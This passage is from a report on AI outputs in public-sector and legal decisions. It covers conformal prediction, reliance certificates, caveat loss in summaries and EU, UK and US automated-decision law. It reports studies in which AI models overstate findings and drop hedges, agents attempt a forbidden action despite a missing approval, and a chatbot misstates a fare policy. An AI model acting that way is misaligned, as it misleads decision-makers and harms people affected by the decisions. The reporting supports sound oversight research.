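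*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the coverage guarantee as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the new case, Y is its true answer and C(X) is the set. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though the sets tend to be larger. It requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900.

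If the office calibrates the method on people with steady jobs and applies it to people with irregular pay, exchangeability fails and the true answer may fall outside the set more than 10% of the time. The guarantee can also fail for the same claimants if a supplier compresses the model to save money, even without retraining it. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the settings under which eight trained language models ran, such as the degree of compression and randomness, and found that tests with unchanged settings could substantially overstate the coverage users would get.

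The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 2% of claimants are overpaid, always giving the set {correctly paid} includes the truth for 98% of claimants but misses every overpayment. The office can get a guarantee for each class by calibrating separately on overpaid and correctly paid claimants. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) calls this class-conditional coverage.

Even class-conditional coverage does not make a flag reliable. We can treat each flag as the set {overpaid} and each unflagged claim as the set {correctly paid}. These sets contain the truth for 90% of overpaid claimants and 95% of the others, so coverage is at least 90% in both classes. Yet only 27% of the {overpaid} sets are right, or 8% when the base rate falls to 0.5%. Coverage is the chance that the set contains the true answer, given whether the claimant was overpaid. The caseworker needs the chance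 that the claimant was overpaid, given the set she sees.

### Attaching limits to one recommendation

An office could record these conditions in a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Sosa and Betancourt value such documents for making a model's intended use explicit, but add that documentation cannot establish validity. A card describes a model, whereas the caseworker receives a flag about one person, and the flag can reach her without the card. Even with the card, she would have to work out whether this claimant is like the people in the tests.

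In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) try to state the limits of a single recommendation from a large language model. They focus on questions where nobody can measure calibration because there is no answer key, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They use "warrant" to mean the scope over which a recommendation has support, whereas Toulmin used it to mean a rule connecting data to a claim.

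The scope starts from the context in the question, here college students. A refinement narrows it, for example to engineering students. An extension either broadens it, for example to all students, or moves to a related group, such as high-school students. Vardi and Sedoc define four categories of warrant and estimate them with four sets of tests, T0 to T3:

| Warrant | Where the recommendation has support | Test results |
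|---|---|---|
| None | Not even in the original context | Fails T0 or T1 |
| Conditional | In the original context, but not in every reasonable refinement | Passes T0 and T1, fails T2 |
| Basic | In the original context and every reasonable refinement, but not in every reasonable extension | Passes T0 to T2, fails T3 |
| Strong | In the original context and every reasonable refinement and extension | Passes all four |

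T0 repeats the same question, ten times in Vardi and Sedoc's main study. T1 changes the wording but not the decision, by swapping the order of the options, asking which is worse instead of which is better, or replacing a word with a close synonym. T2 covers eight narrower contexts and T3 eight broader or related ones. A single reversal fails a test, and passing a later test does not make up for it. If the model picks a laptop for college students but a tablet for art students, for example, the laptop recommendation has conditional warrant. The results form what Vardi and Sedoc call a reliance certificate, which also records how many variations were tested at each stage and how many reversed the model's answer.

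They deliberately leave "supported" and "reasonable" undefined, as philosophers often do with similar notions. But they insist that whoever judges whether a variation is reasonable must ignore whether the recommendation survives it. Otherwise a supplier could dismiss every awkward case as unreasonable.

### How well the certificate works

The main study used 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics, each offering two options. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote variations of these questions. To check the variations, 18 people compared 24 of them with the originals, and a majority saw the intended relationship, such as a narrower context, in 23. Vardi and Sedoc then ran the tests on seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol received no warrant for 25 of its recommendations and strong warrant for 36, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B received no warrant for 81.

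Vardi and Sedoc also prepared 40 questions, in ten sets of four, and fixed each question's category in advance. Subject experts wrote half of the sets and independently checked the rest. For five of the six models tested, the certificate's categories showed a statistically significant rise in the expected order. The exception was GPT-4.1 nano, which received no warrant on 36 of the 40 questions. Individual errors were still common, and even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the prescribed category on only 60% of the questions.

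The third check compared the certificates with people's opinions, on the reasoning that people should agree more about a recommendation that holds in more contexts. About 20 people answered each of the 100 questions. Their agreement rose with warrant for all seven models, and the correlation was significant for six, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59. Using the T3 tests to separate strong from basic warrant did not significantly improve the prediction of human agreement for any model, perhaps because few recommendations fell into the basic category.

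Certificates also revealed instability that stated confidence did not show. Two models stated 100% confidence when asked whether an artist does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but then failed both T0 and T1. Across the 100 questions, adding the warrant category to stated confidence significantly improved the prediction of human agreement for five of the seven models. For the other two, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the seven, the improvement could have been due to chance.

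### When a model is consistently wrong

All four tests look for changes in a model's answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass them. Suppose someone had tested the averaging formula in Australia's Robodebt scheme by asking whether a person with an annual income of A$19,500 owed a debt. The formula would have returned yes on every run and in any wording, even if the person had earned all the money before claiming benefits, a detail that should have reversed the answer. The tests could then have produced a certificate showing strong warrant for a debt that did not exist.

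Vardi and Sedoc accept that this can happen. They describe a "stubborn" model that earns strong warrant for every recommendation, and suggest that organisations test models on varied questions before using them. Such tests would expose a model that never changes its answer, but not one that usually responds to context and is consistently wrong about one subject. They also found that the more capable models in each family matched the prescribed categories more closely. On the 30 prepared questions for which experts had a preferred answer, the model had chosen that answer whenever a certificate showed any warrant. That is encouraging, but 30 questions with answers clear enough for experts to settle in advance provide little evidence about contested ones.

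Human agreement cannot settle whether an answer is correct either. The people in the study split almost evenly over whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, yet two Claude models' answers received strong warrant. The certificate cannot show whether those answers reflected information that many respondents lacked or a consistent mistake. Limited testing can only make the warrant look stronger than it is, because a pipeline that tries only eight refinements may miss a ninth that would have reversed the answer.

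Vardi and Sedoc conclude that a certificate should be "one input into the reliance decision" rather than a rule for when to act. The same certificate might be enough for a low-stakes decision that is easy to reverse and too little for a high-stakes one. It can also show a reviewer what to check. If there is no warrant, she needs to find out whether the recommendation has any basis. If the warrant is conditional, she needs to know which kind of case she has, and if it is basic, whether anyone plans to apply the advice more widely. Vardi and Sedoc have not tested whether people who see a certificate make better decisions. Such a test would need questions whose answers eventually become known, but the certificate is meant mainly for questions whose answers do not.

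## How reasons and caveats are lost on the way to a decision

An error rate or a certificate can help a decision-maker only if it reaches her. In most organisations, one person analyses, another summarises and a third approves, and each rewrites what the last one wrote. Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that this can produce a badly supported decision even when everyone does competent work.

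### Qualification attrition

Hill calls the cause qualification attrition, which happens when analysis passing from stage to stage loses, weakens or obscures assumptions, uncertainty, provenance, dependencies, dissent or conditions that bear on whether the decision is justified. In his example, an analyst writes with moderate confidence that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available, but the executive reads that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". This can happen just because each summary leaves something out, unlike semantic laundering, which requires software that wrongly treats a model's text as an observation.

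Hill calls the result a formation–authorisation gap. This is the difference between the grounds and qualifications a justified decision requires and those the person with authority can still find, understand and challenge.

Suppose an analyst at the benefits office attaches a note to the claimant's flag, and a manager later approves repayment demands in batches. The note might change like this:

| Stage | Text | What has dropped out |
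|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note | "Possible £600 overpayment. 27% of such flags are right. Payroll data unverified." | Nothing |
| AI summary in the case file | "Payroll mismatch suggests £600 overpayment. Payroll data unverified." | How often such flags are right |
| Caseworker's note | "Payroll records point to £600 overpayment." | That nobody has checked the payroll data |
| Manager's approval list | "Overpayment, £600. Recover." | Where the figure came from |
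| Letter to the claimant | "You owe £600." | What the debt is for |

If each handover keeps a caveat with probability p, independently of the other handovers, the caveat survives n handovers with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.8, a caveat has a 51% chance of reaching the manager after three handovers and a 41% chance of reaching the claimant after four. The chance that both of the analyst's caveats reach the claimant is 17%, if each is lost independently. For a single caveat to have a 90% chance of surviving all four handovers, p would have to be about 0.97. The office could do better by having the manager read the analyst's own note.

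A document can be shortened without losing the reasons and caveats behind a decision. "Possible £600 overpayment, 27% likely, payroll unchecked" keeps everything the manager needs, while a forty-page report can make the same facts hard to find. Losing reasons and caveats is also a separate problem from model opacity. A manager can make a justified decision using a model nobody can interpret, as long as she knows its error rates and limits, and a fully explainable model doesn't help her if the analyst doesn't pass on the explanation.

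Hill sets out four propositions:

1. The more qualifications disappear between analysis and approval, the wider the gap, even if each contributor is competent.
2. A wider gap makes an organisation more likely to act on inadequate grounds, even when the task is no harder, the analysis is just as good and each person relies on it appropriately.
3. In ambiguous cases, a challenge based on independent evidence preserves more qualifications than further outputs based on the same premises, provided the approver can see what the challenge uncovered.
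4. Once a gap exists, narrowing it while keeping the approver's power to intervene reduces accountability risk more than adding a nominal human approval. Accountability risk is the chance that nobody can properly justify the decision, or that blame falls on someone who had no control over it.

Hill's account is theoretical, and he has no data of his own. He suggests experiments that keep the analysis the same and vary only whether its qualifications reach the approver. He says that if the gap explains nothing beyond the quality of the analysis, people's reliance on it and the ordinary decision process, then his account synthesizes existing ideas and is not a theoretical advance. He also accepts that the problem is older than AI, though AI may worsen it by producing more intermediate versions, faster and in more polished form.

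### How AI summaries broaden findings

The first link in Hill's chain, a summary that drops qualifications, is easier to test than the whole chain. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. A summary's conclusion was counted as broader than the original if it replaced a specific or quantified group with a whole category, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

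In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients but omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison.

A broad conclusion of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. On full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by the GPT and DeepSeek models tested than in summaries by medical experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies generally made broad conclusions more common, raising ChatGPT-4o's count from 65 to 80.

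These figures measure departures from the original text. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim, and a change of tense may be harmless. How much an unquantified statement misleads also depends on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements differently.

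Newer models still overstate, at least when they write research reports from many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored the main conclusions of such reports against the documents they cited. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that were materially stronger or broader than the evidence ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The share for Claude Opus 5.5 was 52%, so the Claude models' earlier advantage did not carry over to this task. A model did the scoring, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its judgments that a conclusion was materially overstated, so the true rates may be lower.

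Other results are more favourable. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 to summarise a clinical consensus on knee rehabilitation and detected no significant difference from experts, though one consensus is a narrow test. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models asked directly about research papers rated the strength of the evidence much as experts did. So current models can often identify a study's limits, but may leave them out of a summary unless someone asks for them.

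### What happens over several handovers

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a news article 100 times. Each new call received only the previous version and an instruction to share "the important parts". About a third of the 26 details they tracked survived. The name of the city always survived, but half the hedges were gone after one handover. At that rate, only 6% would remain after four.

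Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Relaying made the tentative versions more assertive but the certain ones less so, and nearly all the difference between them disappeared. At the benefits office, a flag with a 27% chance of being right and one with a 77% chance could therefore reach the manager in equally confident language.

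The instruction given to a model makes a large difference to how faithfully it relays information. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, told models to pass on a complete brief of twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines. After six handovers, a strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every format tested, and all of them when told to convey every fact and copy numbers and names exactly. A much weaker model kept 61% to 82%. When *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier relay experiment without its instruction to be accurate, the message drifted from the original significantly faster.

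This does not necessarily contradict the finding that an accuracy instruction made summaries worse, because that instruction only told models not to introduce inaccuracies, whereas Zeng's told them what to keep. Zeng also tested concrete facts, which may survive more easily than doubts about them.

### Whether readers act differently

Losing a caveat matters most if someone would have acted differently on seeing it. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave people either original or relayed texts to read. People who read the relayed version of the tentative passage about sweeteners found it more credible than those who read the original (4.4 versus 3.8 on a seven-point scale), and thought its level of confidence more appropriate. But they were no more willing to use sweeteners. The original had so many hedges that readers may simply have preferred the smoother writing.

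*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested the effect on plans more directly, using a language model as the reader. When a chatbot had stored a user's preference for short answers, it left out information that mattered to the user's decision. But the share of harmful or uninformed plans rose only from 20% to 23% in one version of the test, and did not change significantly in the others. The reader model could fill gaps from its own knowledge, and became less confident when answers were very short. A manager at the benefits office cannot use general knowledge to work out whether anyone checked this claimant's payroll record.

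None of these experiments gave a caveat to someone who could approve or refuse a real decision. The evidence that caveats disappear is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how many decisions they would have changed.

### Required fields

An office can stop a caveat from disappearing by requiring every later form to include a field for it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In each task, a reviewing agent correctly found that an action lacked a requirement, such as security approval for sending a document. A handoff note then described the missing approval as a formality to complete later, for example. The agent that received the note could see the approval was missing but often tried to send the document anyway.

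Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 of these notes by adding four fields: a stop label, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. Agents recognised the requirement 99% of the time, up from 6%, and attempts at the forbidden action fell from 85% to zero. Without the stop label, they recognised the requirement only 41% of the time. In a separate test, adding just the unmet condition reduced the share of agents choosing the forbidden action only slightly, from 81% to 73%.

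The tasks were artificial, and the researchers had told the receiving agents to obey an explicit stop but treat caveats as non-binding. The result therefore supports pairing a label with a rule that the recipient must follow. For the £600 flag, the fields could state that the office must not demand repayment until someone has checked the claimant's payslips, that a caseworker can do the check, and that the office may write to ask for the payslips in the meantime.

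Fields can also preserve false or ambiguous information. When Zeng replaced a name with a false one partway through a chain, the false name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of cases. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a number can survive without its connection to what it qualifies. A field containing only "27%" might mean the chance of an overpayment or the share of her benefit to deduct.

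### Links and dissent

A link lets the approver skip the intermediate versions only if she follows it. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers then gave both models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both, and had them write new reports. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

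| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The link also has to lead to the right part of the source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. Links to the analyst's note and the payroll record would be more useful to the manager than a link to the AI summary.

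Dissent needs similar protection. When Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a text that presented three views on data privacy, on average fewer than one of the three survived. In a test with competing political arguments, weaker arguments suffered most from appearing alongside stronger ones. An analyst who objects to a repayment demand should therefore be able to give the manager her objection in her own words, with the evidence. Asking a second model to argue against the demand is a poor substitute if, as Hill warns, that model relies on the same sources and premises as the first.

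### Too many caveats

Keeping every caveat would create a different problem. *LProp* (2026) points out that detailed accounts of uncertainty add overhead to each handover between agents, and people have limited time to read. Warnings may also fail to help people who read them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries often influenced participants who had marked those summaries as unhelpful. The study suggests that encouraging scepticism may not help people who are already sceptical but don't realise that the summary has swayed them.

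Some caveats mainly protect their authors. An analyst who adds "results may be inaccurate" to every file can later say that she warned the manager, but she hasn't told the manager which files to question. Hill says that preserving qualifications may have drawbacks that researchers still need to study, including delay, information overload and this kind of defensive documentation.

The office can choose which caveats to keep by asking whether each one could change the decision. The 27% figure must reach the manager because, on the costs assumed earlier, it justifies a review but not an immediate demand. A note that the true figure might be 25% or 30% can stay in the analyst's file, since the right decision would be the same.

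The warning "Payroll data unverified" could also change the decision, but the manager will probably stop noticing it if it appears on all 6,700 flags. The office can instead have its software hold each letter until a caseworker has recorded the result of a payroll check.

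## When a score or recommendation counts as a decision in law

Holding every letter until a caseworker has checked the payroll record may also change which legal rules apply to the benefits office. EU data protection law gives people extra protection against significant decisions that software makes alone. Whether a claimant gets that protection can depend on how seriously the caseworker checked the record and on which step counts as the decision.

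### The conditions in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers anything done to a person that meets three conditions:

1. It is a decision about that person.
2. It is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, for example to predict whether she will repay a loan.
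3. It has legal effects for her, or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The processing need not involve AI. Robodebt's averaging formula, for example, could meet the second condition.

Many disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by adding a token human step. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

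The third condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, is easier to apply to public benefits. The guidelines give the denial of child benefit or housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain its own suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, a right the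 EU Court of Justice interpreted in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment.

### SCHUFA and the credit score

Article 22 is hard to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German bank refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving a negative report from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

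In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. For the facts, they relied on the German court that had referred the case, which had found that a low score almost always led to the refusal of a loan.

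The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and it might not apply to the bank either if a bank employee had some part in the refusal. OQ could ask the bank to explain the score, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA would know, but the GDPR's rule on automated decisions would not require it to tell her.

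In this report's terms, a credit score is an output, and the bank commits itself only when it refuses the loan. The EU court attached the legal duties of a decision to the score because the bank exercised little judgement of its own afterwards. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions for its scoring. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring could provide one, and the EU court left that question to the German court.

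They did not define "draws strongly", so the same score may be a decision when one bank refuses everyone below 90, and only information when another bank reads the whole application. A credit agency's duties therefore depend on how banks use its scores, which it may not be able to observe. The German court noted that a good score did not guarantee a loan, so a bank could draw strongly on the score when it refuses people and much less when it accepts them.

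### Applying the rule to a benefits flag

If the benefits office were in the EU, the answer would depend on what happened after the model flagged a claim:

| What the office does with a flag | Does Article 22 apply to the debt? |
|---|---|
| A caseworker checks the claimant's payslips and decides whether she owes money | Probably not |
| A caseworker approves a debt for every flag | Probably |
| Software sends the notice and starts deductions | Yes |

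In the middle case, a court could reach the same result in two ways. It could find that the caseworker's approval is a token step, so the debt is based solely on automated processing. Or it could follow *SCHUFA* and treat the flag as the decision. The judges' worry about a gap applies less here, because one office holds both the flag and the debt, and the claimant can ask it about either.

Approval rates are useful evidence of whether caseworkers exercise judgement, but only alongside the accuracy of the flags. Of the office's 6,700 flags, 4,900 are mistaken, so careful caseworkers should reject about 73%. If they reject only 2%, or 134 flags, at least 4,766 people will receive a demand for money they do not owe. It would then be hard to argue that the caseworkers were really checking. But if 99% of the flags were right, careful caseworkers would also approve nearly all of them, so a court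 could not tell from the approval rate alone whether they were checking.

If Article 22 does apply, the office needs an exception. It has no contract with the claimant, and she can hardly consent freely when the office controls her income. It therefore needs a law that authorises automated debt decisions and contains suitable safeguards.

Even on its strictest reading, Article 22 does not require the debt to be correct. If caseworkers studied every file and then applied Robodebt's averaging formula by hand, Article 22 would not apply, but claimants would still be billed for money they did not owe. They would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, or the benefits legislation itself.

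### The proposed rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, while the new one would list the situations in which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

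That change would affect a bank that receives 200 loan applications a day and has enough staff to read them. Under the 2018 guidelines, the bank would struggle to show that automation is necessary, because a less intrusive method would work. Under the Commission's wording, having enough staff would no longer weaken the bank's case, though applicants could still ask for human intervention and contest a refusal.

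AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban that the proposal would loosen. *SCHUFA* supports AK Europa's reading of the present law, since the court held that Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

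Regulators were milder in a joint opinion issued in February 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPB brings together the national privacy authorities, and the EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), they said they wanted lawmakers to clarify the changes to make them "meaningful and legally sound", and they listed Article 22 among the provisions that needed fine-tuning. They objected most strongly to a different proposal, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data.

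National governments negotiated several drafts in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But an accompanying recital, a passage in the law's preamble, adopted the Commission's position that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if software was not the only way to make it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, so this draft would have helped the bank but left more room for argument than the Commission's text.

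The April text was a working draft and does not settle the Council's final position on Article 22. Ambassadors agreed that position on 21 October 2026 in document 14756/26 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Rudl expects the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions have to negotiate. Until they agree and the new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

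For a benefits office, the argument over contracts matters little. Its automated debts would need authority from a statute under either version.

### The AI Act and the right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems even when a caseworker's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, of which there are two kinds. The first is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The second is AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits.

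A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only carries out a preparatory task. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, so the benefits model would very probably be high-risk even if caseworkers checked every flag. Its supplier would have to document and test it and design it for human oversight under Article 14, and the office would also have duties when using it.

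Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems used in critical infrastructure are excluded. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

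Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. If software alone decided that a claimant owes a debt, the claimant can use the GDPR to ask about the logic involved. Article 86 is most useful when a caseworker considered the software's flag and then made the decision, because the claimant may have no such right under the GDPR.

She will probably have to wait for it. Annex III systems were due to come under the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed those rules to 2 December 2027. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), and it became Regulation 2026/1744. The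 delay was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to an updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027. The delay until then covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date. A claimant could argue that Article 86 already covers her case because the case involves a system "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists.

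The better argument is that the claimant cannot yet use the Article 86 right to an explanation. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in one of the delayed sections. The duties that would make an explanation possible are also delayed. Until December 2027, the supplier need not give the office the required instructions, the office need not keep the system's logs, and nobody has to tell the claimant that the office used a high-risk system. The Act's main list of breaches that carry fines omits Article 86. A claimant could still test the literal reading in court, but an office has little reason to prepare for requests for explanations now.

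Some claimants may have to wait beyond December 2027 for a right to an explanation. The Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that keeps its current model unchanged could therefore argue that it owes no explanations under Article 86 until then.

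### The UK, California and Colorado

Britain has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data when software alone makes a significant decision. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, so an office could not automate a disability benefit decision as freely as a decision based on payroll records.

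A decision is solely automated under the British Act if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone assessing this has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. UK courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but need not follow it, because the judgment came after the UK left the EU. The main weakness for the claimant who supposedly owes £600 is that the safeguards let her challenge an automated debt, but the Act does not generally require the office to wait for her challenge before it starts deductions.

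California's rules, issued by its privacy regulator, apply to businesses, so they would not cover a government benefits office. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare. To stay outside the rules, a business needs a person who can interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, the business must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it used the output, and let people opt out, although in some cases it may offer an appeal to a person instead. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

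Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 covering AI that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and the required impact assessments, but still covers technology that materially influences a decision made by a human. People who receive an adverse decision will be entitled to an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review.

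| Law | How much the output must influence the decision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No meaningful human involvement, or a third party draws strongly on a score | In force, amendment under negotiation |
| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | In force |
| California's rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Compliance due on 1 January 2027 |
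| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Materially influences the decision | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | The organisation bases the decision on the output | Probably no practical effect until 2 December 2027 |

Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants, and a recruiter reads the ranking and the CVs carefully before rejecting someone. The British and Californian rules would not cover that rejection, and GDPR Article 22 probably would not either. Colorado's law would cover it from January 2027 if the ranking materially influenced the recruiter, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act could cover it once the Act's high-risk rules apply.

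A law that stops applying when a human is involved encourages employers to add a recruiter. Applicants benefit if the recruiter exercises real judgement, but they lose the right to an explanation of a ranking that may still have influenced the result. Colorado's approach avoids this trade-off but makes proof harder, because an applicant cannot easily show that a ranking influenced a recruiter who says she would have rejected him anyway.

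### Liability without a decision

An AI output can create legal liability even when no organisation has used it to make a decision. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

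British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada in February 2024. The airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, gave him inaccurate information without taking reasonable care, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. Rivers also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

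The chatbot had no authority to grant a reduced fare, and Rivers did not need to find that it had. The test under Article 22 and *SCHUFA* is how far an organisation relied on an output about someone. Here the customer, Moffatt, relied on the output and made the decision himself by buying the tickets, so there was no automated decision about him of the kind Article 22 covers.

The ruling does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia, and claims against public bodies often face extra obstacles. But a benefits office could cause the same kind of harm. If its chatbot wrongly told a claimant that she didn't have to report a second job, she could build up an overpayment by following the advice. A later check of her payroll record would correctly show that she had received too much, but the caseworker would need the chat log to see why.

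## Human oversight before a decision takes effect

Human oversight is a person's power to understand, question, change or stop the use of an AI output before it takes effect. Some laws apply only when software decides alone, so a benefits office has a legal reason to have a caseworker handle the software's flag before a letter goes to the claimant. How much this helps claimants depends on how many wrong flags the caseworker stops.

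Suppose she reviews all 6,700 of the benefits office's flags, and rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 4,900 | 1,800 | 6,700 |
| Rejected | 2,940 | 180 | 3,120 |
| Approved | 1,960 | 1,620 | 3,580 |

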